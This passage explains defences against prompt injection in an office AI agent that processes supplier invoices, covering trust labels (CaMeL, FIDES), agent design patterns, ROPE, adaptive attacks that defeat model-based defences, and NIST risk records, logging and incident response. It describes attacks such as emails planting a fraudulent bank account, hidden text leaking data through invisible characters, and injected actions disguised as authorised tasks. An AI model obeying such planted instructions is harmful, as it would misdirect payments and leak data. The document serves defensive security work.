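email   = find_invoice_email(supplier="S-0417")
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
order   = find_open_order(supplier="S-0417")
pay(account=account, amount=order.total)
```

The interpreter labels each value as it runs. Only the trust labels matter here, because the trust rule governs payments.

| Value | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier number S-0417 | The clerk's request | Trusted |
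| The email and its invoice | Anyone with the mailbox address | Untrusted |
| The account number | The quarantined model, reading the email | Untrusted |
| The order total, £1,840 | A purchase order, found by a trusted supplier number | Trusted |
| The payment's details | The account number and the order total | Untrusted |

On the last line, the interpreter finds an untrusted account number where the policy requires a trusted one, and stops before sending the request to the payment program. The interpreter checks only the label, so it doesn't matter how convincing the email was.

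The program looks up the order by the supplier number the clerk chose. If it had used an order number from the invoice, the total would have been untrusted too, because the attacker could have picked which order the program found. Only the purchase order's total is trusted, since staff may paste a supplier's own words into the description.

If the system asks the clerk to approve the new account and the clerk does, the money goes to the attacker. A better program would take the account number from the supplier register, so the real supplier would get paid.

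The register is safe only if stored data keeps its labels. Suppose an earlier task had copied the attacker's number into the register. In Costa and colleagues' system, whatever a tool writes keeps its label, so the system would also stop a payment to that number next month. An ordinary database doesn't store the label, so the number would later look like the company's own record. The same applies to the assistant's saved notes.

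The company's existing rule that payments go only to registered accounts protects against this attack as well as labels do, and it is much simpler. Labels are more useful where no list of permitted values exists, as with the contents of an email.

### When the next step depends on the email

If the clerk asks the assistant to deal with whatever the paper supplier wants, the right steps depend on what is in the email. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as this kind, including more than 40% of those in the banking and Slack environments.

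The FIDES system plans as it goes. It hides data in a variable only when reading the data would make the context less trusted or more secret. The planning model can use the variable without opening it, or query a quarantined model about its contents. It can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the rules block most later actions.

The quarantined model's answer can be restricted to a fixed set of options, such as yes or no. A yes or no gives an attacker one bit of influence, too little to carry an instruction, so a policy may let the planning model act on it. In the invoice assistant, the quarantined model could classify each email as an invoice, a reminder or a complaint. A hostile email could still be misclassified, but it could not produce an answer outside those three categories. Costa and colleagues left this refinement out of their AgentDojo tests because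 few tasks needed it.

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The percentages are the shares of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. FIDES recovered some of the lost usefulness in every area except travel, where many tools were already allowed to work with untrusted data and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, the travel result rose to 68%. Better models should therefore reduce the loss of usefulness, but not eliminate it. Many of the banking tasks failed because the agent refused to follow instructions in a file, as the rules require.

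No attack achieved a forbidden action with the rules on, but 21 did with them off, because the model was free to open the variables in which FIDES still hid untrusted data. The result with the rules on also depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a company labelling its own mailbox and database would not know in advance where attacks will appear.

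FIDES guarantees only that protected data doesn't flow directly to a place outsiders can read. An outsider who can see which actions the agent takes may still learn something about that data. For example, if the assistant sends reminders only to suppliers whose contracts are ending, a reminder reveals this to the supplier even if it quotes no confidential document. Blocking such indirect flows would require forbidding almost every visible action after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

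### Fewer approvals, but larger ones

Several of the same Microsoft researchers later argued that the rules' drawbacks should be measured by how often a person has to approve an action, rather than by task completion, because many commercial agents require approval for every consequential action. An agent using OpenAI's o3-mini that asked every time needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. When it used labels and asked only about calls that broke a rule, it needed about 32 and completed just as many tasks. FIDES needed about 19.

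Kolluri and colleagues reduced the number of user approvals further with Prudentia, which gives the planning model the rules and lets it prompt the user to endorse a whole piece of data. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals, compared with 37 for FIDES, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

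These figures come from tasks without attacks, and the researchers assumed that people would refuse every malicious request, but Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did not refuse them all. Endorsement also makes a mistake more serious, because a line the user misses in the email can influence everything the agent does afterwards. It is therefore better suited to a short message from a known colleague than to a long document such as a six-page invoice.

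### Simpler patterns for agents with one job

A company that needs an agent for one kind of work may not need a full labelling system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to limit an agent, based on the principle that once the agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

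| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, since the model doesn't read it |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the details of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misjudged |
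| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text and returns variables | Falsify what is in the variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Alter content that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer through the retrieved results |

Context minimisation mainly protects against hostile text in the user's own request. Map-reduce suits tasks such as finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accounts department. A separate model can read each file and answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Hostile instructions in a file can at worst cause that file to be emailed, which its author could also have achieved by sending a real invoice.

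An agent that commits to a plan can still leak data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that replies to an attacker's email. The plan contains only a search and a reply, but hidden text in the email could influence what the assistant searches for and make it encode the results in the reply as invisible characters. Dual LLM alone has the same problem if the quarantined model can see anything sensitive. A reader rule would catch the leak, so these patterns work better with secrecy labels. The researchers support the patterns with ten case studies, not measured attack rates, so a company that adopts a pattern still has to test it.

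### Choosing acceptable sources for each task

ROPE, a design from August 2026, avoids both the fixed plan and the spreading labels. The agent may read anything and change its plan freely, and ROPE checks where the important details of each action came from:

1. Before deployment, the company lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with the details that could do harm, such as a payee. Each detail gets a default rule on where its value may come from.
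2. For each task, a language model called the router reads the user's request but no emails or other tool results. It notes which sources the user named and adjusts the rules.
3. As the agent works, a program records who wrote each text, using evidence that the text itself can't forge, such as an authenticated sender address.
4. Before a sensitive tool call, a program checks that each guarded value appears, complete, in a text from an acceptable source.

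Acceptable sources can include the request, messages from an authenticated sender the user named, and the user's own records. If the clerk says "send the summary to the address in Lily's email", the system accepts an address from Lily's authenticated message but rejects the same address if it comes from a stranger's message that claims to be from Lily.

Ma and colleagues proved that a value found only in text an attacker could have written never reaches a guarded detail. The proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly, that nobody can add untrusted values to the records, and that the company's list of sensitive details is complete. ROPE checks that a value appears in an acceptable source but not why the agent chose it, so an attacker might still steer a payment to the wrong registered supplier. This check is also hard to apply to message text and to amounts the agent calculates.

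On AgentDyn, 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks succeeded against ROPE, depending on the model. With GPT-4o-mini and no attacks, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, 46.7% without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. Several of the ROPE researchers also helped build AgentDyn, and the agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so the size of ROPE's lead may not carry over to a current model in an office. The low attack rate should carry over better because it depends on a check that doesn't use a model.

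In one test with no attack, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it according to the instructions on the bill. ROPE refused the payment because the payee's account number appeared only on the bill. It would have refused an account number supplied by an attacker in the same way. Of the 96 attack-free tasks that failed after a refusal, 83 failed for this reason. The invoice assistant would routinely have the same problem with new suppliers, so someone has to check their account numbers by other means.

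The benchmarks' fixed attack succeeded against ROPE in 51 cases, counting AgentDojo, AgentDyn and every model tested:

- In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel the attacker was promoting.
- In 21, it was in the contents of a message to a permitted recipient, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague.
- In 7, the user had left a sensitive detail entirely to text the attacker could write.

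The 23 replies show the same weakness as the false summary in the dual-LLM pattern. None of these designs stops false content that changes an answer without changing an action, and Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude it. If the clerk pays, cancels or complains because of the assistant's summary, there is no tool call for the software to check. Showing the source of each statement would help, because a clerk who knows that the cancellation comes from the supplier's own email can ask the supplier to confirm it.

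The attack success rate also depends on which model serves as the router. It was 0.3% with Claude Opus 4.8, the router in the main tests, and rose to 5.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model that relaxed too many rules. Forbidding the router to relax any default reduced the rate to zero for every router tested, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks.

### Attackers who know the design

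Narisetty and colleagues pointed out in June 2026 that much of the evidence for defences outside the model comes from tests against fixed lists of attacks, and that defences inside the model had looked strong on such tests until Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty and colleagues also tested one defence outside the model, Progent, against an attacker who knew how it worked.

The experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, with every injection task, and was repeated three times. The same model wrote Progent's policies. The adaptive attack targeted this reliance on a model by presenting the attacker's action as an authorised part of the task, so that the model would permit it when writing the policy.

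| Condition | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack may have been weak. The researchers suspect that disguising the instruction made the agent itself less likely to follow it. No attack succeeded on the office tasks even without a defence, so those tasks could not be used to compare security. Progent also multiplied the number of model calls by about 15. LaunchSafe, the company behind the study, builds products on this kind of defence, though the researchers call the result one small data point.

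Ma and colleagues used a stronger attacker, a program that rewrote each attack over several rounds against the running defence. Attacks on Progent then succeeded more than 12% of the time on two of the three models tested. The success rate against DRIFT, in which a language model judges whether an action fits the user's intent, rose from 7.1% to 28.5% on one model. The rate against ROPE hardly changed. PFI, which also relies on the origin of data, remained mostly effective, but the rate against it exceeded 10% on one model.

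These results suggest that the model-based parts of a defence are the most likely to fail, even when an ordinary program makes the final check. A buyer should therefore ask which decisions a model makes, what it reads while making them, and whether anyone who knew the design has attacked it. ROPE's result would be more convincing if it came from an independent team, because ROPE's designers also helped to build the automated attacker.

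### Who writes the rules, and when they may change

Someone has to decide which sources to trust, which actions count as consequential, and which details of those actions need trusted values. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that this burden falls on users, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that it makes him "deeply nervous". Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so failing to label the data from one connector can silently undo the protection. A company should reverse that default if its software allows.

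Even a carefully written rule can block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. Xiang and colleagues examine a CaMeL rule that requires a payment's recipient to come from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient is named only in the bill. But if the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a hostile web page can inflate the amount, which the rule doesn't check.

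Xiang and colleagues conclude that agents in changing conditions need to revise both plans and policies. An agent told to fix a crashing program, for example, can't know which log files it will need until it has seen the first error. Because these revisions give untrusted text a way to influence the policies, Xiang and colleagues argue that some of the resulting decisions will need a language model. That model would see a structured description of the proposed change, such as "replace this web address with that one", but never the web page or email that prompted it, and would judge whether the change fits the user's task.

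That gives up the guarantee that made these designs attractive. Xiang and colleagues accept this and aim instead to make easy attacks fail and difficult ones take a lot of effort, as a company does when it knows its staff sometimes fall for phishing. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that a judge with restricted input would resist an attacker who had studied the judge. There is little reason to take that risk with the invoice assistant, because its job is narrow enough for fixed rules. With a coding agent, however, fixed rules may block so much that people switch them off.

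Some questions would need a person's answer even if the model were perfect. If a clerk asks for "urgent" emails, only the clerk knows whether that means emails with a deadline today or emails from the director. Xiang and colleagues suggest settling such points at the start of a task, so that the agent interrupts less later. They also suggest that in many settings, an agent that detects a planted instruction in a document should probably not use the rest of it. If an invoice contains hidden instructions, the company would do better to set it aside and phone the supplier, even though the total may be correct.

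## Recording the risk, accepting what remains and watching for attacks

Some attacks can still cause a loss after the company has restricted the invoice assistant, so someone has to decide whether that loss is acceptable. That person needs a written record of the facts, and later reviewers need the same record to check whether those facts still hold.

### What the AI RMF asks for

Under MEASURE 2.7, an organisation evaluates and documents a system's "security and resilience". NIST sets no method or pass mark, so brief testing could satisfy the wording. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST more specifically suggests that organisations regularly check that their security measures still work, and measure how many of the recommendations from security checks they carry out.

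MANAGE 1.3 covers responses to high-priority risks, which an organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept. For example, it can mitigate a risk by removing the assistant's permission to edit the supplier register, transfer part of a risk by insuring against payment fraud, or avoid a risk by having staff handle the largest supplier's invoices themselves. The profile advises organisations to mitigate, transfer or avoid any risk above their tolerance, which in effect limits acceptance to risks within it.

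MANAGE 1.4 calls for a record of "negative residual risks", which NIST defines as the sum of all unmitigated risks to end users and to anyone who later acquires the system. The definition doesn't require the sum to be small. It also leaves out some likely victims of an attack on the invoice assistant, such as suppliers whose bank details leak, since they are neither users nor buyers. The company should include them. It should also add up the risks from its scenarios, because six individually tolerable risks may be too much in total.

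MANAGE 4.1 requires an organisation to implement, not just write, its plan for monitoring the system after deployment. The plan must cover user feedback, overrides, incident response, recovery, changes and retirement. For injection, this means keeping logs, setting alerts and naming someone who can switch the agent off.

Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations should document the risks they will not or cannot measure. Otherwise, a reader may assume that an untested attack is harmless.

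### The records that US agencies keep

US federal agencies follow NIST's older Risk Management Framework (SP 800-37), which is separate from the AI RMF despite the similar name. NIST says organisations can use the two together. Private companies don't have to follow the federal framework, but its records are a useful model because they keep the analysis, the design, the unfinished work and the decision apart.

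| SP 800-53 control | Record | What it should contain on injection |
|---|---|---|
| RA-3 | Risk assessment | Who could plant text and by what route, with the likelihood and harm of each scenario |
| PL-2 | System security plan | The agent's model, tools, accounts and content sources, and the software that enforces each control |
| CA-5 | Plan of action and milestones | Each weakness the company intends to fix, with an owner, a date and the current status |
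| CA-6 | Authorization to operate | A senior official's decision, with its conditions and expiry date |

The right-hand column applies general controls to agents because NIST has not yet published its overlay for them. The security plan also has to define the system's boundary correctly. If the company leaves the shared price list outside it, nobody will assess who can edit the list.

The plan of action required by CA-5 suits some injection weaknesses better than others. According to trackr.live's practitioner's guide, *CA — Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, the plan gives each finding either a fix or "a defensible deferral date". The company can set a date for adding a check to its payment program, but not for making the model immune to planted instructions. Somebody should therefore accept the model's remaining weakness openly in the authorization decision.

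NIST's discussion of CA-6, reprinted by myctrl.tools, describes authorisations as decisions in which senior officials "explicitly accept the risk". A developer or vendor can't make that decision for them. UpGuard's *CA-6* lists documents that show an organisation has met the control, including a letter that names the system and its boundary, the conditions of acceptance and an expiry date.

### An entry for the changed bank account

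A small company can record most of this in a risk register, a list with one entry for each risk. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft from October 2026, explains how registers for technology risks can feed into an organisation's overall risk profile. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) adds that the aim is to describe scenarios in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. A finance director can weigh £48,000 against other uses of the money more easily than a rating of "medium".

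The table shows a useful entry for the changed-bank-account scenario beside a weak one. The names and the new figures are invented.

| Field | Useful entry | Weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Someone posing as a supplier emails an invoice with a new account number. The assistant reads it during another task, and the attacker's account ends up in the supplier register. | Prompt injection through email |
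| Attempts | About 14 a year, from a search of last year's mailbox. Those emails targeted staff, so this is a rough guide. | Unlikely |
| Test | 12 November 2026: 40 emails with 10 requests each. The model tried to edit the register in 6 of 400 trials (1.5%), and the payment program refused all 6. Nobody revised the emails that failed. | Vendor reports 0% attack success |
| Controls | The payment program gives the assistant no permission to edit the register. Before changing an account, staff phone the supplier on the number already on file. | The prompt forbids changes to bank details. Staff have had training. |
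| What still gets through | The assistant reports the new account as genuine, and an employee enters it without phoning. Staff logged no call for 3 of the last 50 changes. | Residual risk: low |
| Not measured | How often the assistant repeats the false claim, and how often staff believe it | |
| Loss | Two months' payments: £3,680 for the paper supplier, £48,000 for the largest supplier | Medium |
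| Owner | Priya Shah, accounts manager | IT |
| Decision | Tom Reid, finance director, 4 December 2026. Accepted until 30 June 2027 for suppliers paid up to £2,500 a month. Refused for larger ones until the payment program holds payments to any changed account for the director's approval, due 31 January 2027. Until then, staff handle those suppliers' emails without the assistant. | Accepted |
| Retest | After a change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions or content sources, or any attempt by the assistant to edit the register | Yearly |

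The split decision is based on a deliberately pessimistic calculation in which all 14 emails concern the same supplier, the assistant repeats every false claim, and staff always believe it. If staff skip the phone call 6% of the time, as in the sample, 14 × 0.06 = 0.84 false changes a year get through. The expected loss is then about £3,090 a year if the target is the paper supplier and £40,320 if it is the largest supplier. The company's limit for this scenario is £5,000. For a supplier paid £2,500 a month, the expected loss is £4,200, just below the limit.

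The £2,000 cap on unapproved payments doesn't help once the false account is in the register, because an employee who reviews a large payment sees a registered account and a matching order.

By the same calculation, halving the number of skipped calls would halve the expected loss. A model that never tried to edit the register would not reduce the loss from this path, because the payment program already refuses the edit. The assistant makes this old fraud more likely to work if people trust its summary more than they would trust the email.

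### How a reviewer tells the two apart

The weak entry gives a reviewer nothing to check because almost nothing in it could be shown to be false, even if every line is true. The "low" rating isn't backed by a number, and the vendor's 0% was measured on an agent with different tools. The prompt's ban on changing bank details is only an instruction to the model, not access control.

The useful entry lets a reviewer check its claims. They can try to edit the register with the assistant's own credentials and confirm that the payment program rejects the attempt. They can rerun one of the six emails that fooled the model, and look for phone records for the next ten account changes. They can also ask the finance director how much money the company might lose. If the director doesn't know, the signature is little evidence that they understood the risk they accepted.

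A detailed record can also mislead if it is out of date, so the reviewer should compare the date of the test with the date the model last changed. The AI RMF also calls for assessors who were not the system's front-line developers, which matters because the person who wrote the 40 emails may not notice what is missing from them.

Some companies will have to undergo outside review. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI in activities such as payments. The framework covers testing, documentation, and internal audit with independent challenge.

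### When to test again

The finance director accepted the risk of a particular system, and some changes make it a different system. According to Cloudaware's *CA-6 Authorization (L)(M)(H)*, an organisation updates its authorization after a "significant change" under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. For an agent, significant changes should include those that look minor to an ordinary IT department.

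| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The 40 emails, then attacks that people or a program revise after each failure |
| New operator's prompt, or a vendor's safeguard switched off | The 40 emails, and ordinary requests from suppliers |
| New tool, permission or login | The list of actions and paths, then tests of any new path to harm |
| New content source, such as a chat channel with suppliers | The list of who can write to it, then attacks planted there |
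| New rule in the payment program | An attempt at each forbidden action with the assistant's credentials |
| A successful attack on a similar agent | The same method, adapted to the assistant |

The vendor may change the model without telling the company. Where the vendor offers a fixed version, the company should use it, and the software around the model should log the version in every run. NIST's profile also suggests reviewing why an organisation first judged a system safe, since a new tool or permission can invalidate one of those reasons.

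Continuous monitoring can replace some of the formal renewals. According to NIST's discussion of CA-6, as reprinted by Open Security Architecture, monitoring keeps the plans, test reports and lists of open work up to date, which reduces the need for a separate reauthorization. This only works if the monitoring would detect the relevant change. For example, a dashboard that counts failed logins won't show that twelve more people can now edit the price list.

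### NIST's proof and the case for continuous updating

The company also needs to watch for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the proof that NIST announced in June 2026 in support of continuous monitoring. It concerns guardrails, a term that here covers filters, policies and other checks on an AI system. The journal version, Vassilev (2026), appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. The argument runs as follows:

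1. Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy blocks. If prompts can be any length, Γ is infinite, because adding harmless words to a blocked prompt produces another one.
2. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a prompt in Γ. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many prompts in Γ.
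3. Suppose a checker, meaning any mechanical procedure that verifies proofs, could verify this statement for some *x*. A program could then search through every prompt in Γ and every possible proof until the checker accepted one, and output that *x*.
4. This program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits for a million. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits and still outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement the checker verified.
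5. The checker therefore can't verify any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

This result applies Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prompts. It assumes that the checker never accepts a false statement. The first form of the result also assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. A second form covers real models, whose context is finite but far too large for anyone to test every text that fits.

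Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof does not establish this. The statement that the checker cannot verify concerns the length of the programs that could output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block the prompt without verifying that statement. The proof also defines Γ as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the prompts in question have not evaded it. No harmful prompt would get past a filter that blocked every prompt, although such a filter would be useless. The conclusion is still plausible for useful filters, but experiments such as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks support it better than the proof does.

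Even if we accept the conclusion in full, it doesn't give a success rate for the invoice assistant or a method for finding the prompt that works. Vassilev notes that the lack of a method leaves room for defenders to make attacks harder. The article is about attacks through the main prompt interface and mentions retrieved documents only as one source of ambiguity. It counts approval workflows and access rules among the guardrails, but the derivation doesn't show how a prompt could make a payment program accept an account that isn't in its register.

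NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. NIST recommends constant red-teaming, updating guardrails against newly found attacks, and limiting the damage so that the organisation can recover quickly "when, not if" an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. The company can also reduce what an attacker could gain. Few people will spend weeks on an attack that brings in £3,680, but some might for £48,000, which is another reason to protect the largest suppliers first.

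### Logs that can reconstruct an attack

SP 800-53's AU-3 control asks for audit records that establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. For an ordinary program this is usually enough. For an agent, an investigator also needs to know whose text was in the context when the model proposed an action. The software around the assistant should therefore log:

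- the employee's request, the model version and the version of the operator's prompt;
- every piece of content the model read, with its source, its route, any check on the sender, and a preserved copy;
- every tool call the model proposed, with its arguments;
- whether software allowed the call, refused it or sent it for approval, and under which rule;
- what each approver saw on screen;
- every note the assistant saved or read, and its final reply.

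A short extract from the invoice assistant's log shows why the whole sequence matters.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | The clerk asks whether the paper supplier's invoice has arrived |
| 09:02:14 | The assistant reads email 8841, which fails the check on its sender |
| 09:02:21 | The model proposes a new account for supplier S-0417, and the payment program refuses |
| 09:02:25 | The assistant replies that the invoice is here and that the supplier has changed banks |
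| 09:40:03 | The clerk enters the new account in the register, with no phone call logged |

The payment program's log contains only the third and fifth events. An investigator who saw only that log might suspect the clerk of fraud. The email and the assistant's reply explain what the clerk did.

The sequence still doesn't prove that the email caused the proposed change. To test that, the company can run the same request several times in a copy of the system, with and without the email. If the model proposes the change only when the email is there, the email almost certainly caused it.

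The assistant must not be able to edit its own logs, and the company has to keep them long enough to investigate a missing payment. The paper supplier takes about two months to chase one, so logs kept for 30 days would be deleted before anyone knew to check them. Six months would be safer. The logs will contain suppliers' bank details and prices, so they need their own access controls.

There is still little official guidance on these points. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work, along with an update to SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response.

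### What should raise an alarm

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary work, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose the assistant handles 200 tasks a day, or 50,000 in a working year, and 14 of the year's tasks involve an email with false bank details. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tasks would produce about 500 false alarms a year. Even if it caught all 14 hostile emails, fewer than 3 in 100 alerts would be real, and staff would soon ignore the alerts.

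An attempt to do something the assistant never needs to do is a much better signal of an attack. No legitimate task requires it to edit the supplier register, so someone should review every refused attempt to do so. They should also review repeated refusals within one task, a connection to an unlisted server, or a new note that contains an account number from an outside email. SP 800-53 covers this kind of monitoring in control SI-4, part of its System and Information Integrity family.

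Such alerts miss an attack that only changes what the assistant tells an employee. One remedy is to add an alert to the register. When anyone enters a new account number, a program can search for it in the emails the assistant has read and show the employee any that contain it. Genuine changes will also match an email, so a match is a reason to phone the supplier but doesn't prove an attack.

### The first response

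If money has left the company, the first step is to phone the bank, because the chance of getting it back falls quickly. Someone should then work through these steps:

1. Stop the task, revoke its token and disable the assistant's account. A token that expires in 15 minutes is no protection if the assistant can obtain another.
2. Preserve the logs and a copy of the suspicious content before anyone cleans up.
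3. Isolate that content everywhere the assistant could find it again, including the archive, shared files and forwarded copies.
4. Check every note saved since the content arrived, and every message the assistant sent to another agent. Remove anything that came from the attacker.
5. Check the payments, emails and register changes made since then, including those that employees made on the assistant's advice.
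6. Fix the gap, rerun the attack in a copy of the system, and only then restore access.

People tend to skip the fourth step because the original email is already gone, but a saved note can outlast it.

The company should decide beforehand who may switch the assistant off and on what grounds. NIST's profile recommends written criteria for deactivating a system and a plan for telling people what to use instead. Whoever has the authority to switch the assistant off will hesitate to do so if no one knows how to process invoices without it.

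Under the incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026, a hijacking is not an SI control incident, but it can still meet the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the practices reprint. Several of the practices are also useful for hijackings, such as sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, rehearsing the response, and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work. The practices also cover near misses, which are events that could easily have become incidents. The company can likewise treat a refused edit to the register as a near miss and investigate it, even though no money moved.

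### Whether the records are only paperwork

A common criticism of security records is that people fill them in for an auditor without making the system any safer. The official wording allows this, since a company could satisfy MANAGE 1.4 by documenting a very large residual risk and doing nothing about it. Copying is another problem. The most common factual error that trackr.live's author sees in write-ups of these federal controls is citing CA-4, which NIST has withdrawn, instead of CA-5 as the control for plans of action. The wrong number does no harm in itself, but it suggests that someone reused an old document without checking it against the current catalogue, and they may not have checked it against the system either.

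This gets worse as the number of entries grows. A company with forty agents and six scenarios for each would have 240 entries, and nobody can keep that many accurate while models change every few months. Updating them also leaves less time to test the agents with attacks or remove permissions.

However, some weaknesses come to light only when someone has to write them down. When the company had to record what still gets through in the invoice assistant's entry, it discovered the skipped phone calls, which no test of the model would have found. The entry also required a decision from a named person, which led the finance director to refuse part of the risk. This is a single invented case rather than a comparison of companies with and without such records, so it shows how a record can help but not how often one does.

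The criticism is right about entries like the weak one. A company is better off without them, because "residual risk: low" can persuade a manager that somebody has assessed the risk. The criticism is less convincing against a short entry that leads to a test, a refusal or a change in the software. The company can write full entries only for scenarios where one successful attack would exceed its risk tolerance, and group the rest. Software can fill in the model version, the test results and the status of open work. For the status of open work, SP 800-53 has an optional addition, CA-5(1), which calls for automated tools to keep the plan of action accurate and current. FedRAMP reproduces it.

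NIST suggests measuring how many recommendations an organisation carries out, which is a simple check. If the company has recorded twenty weaknesses and fixed three after a year, the critics are right about that company, even if its entries are well written.
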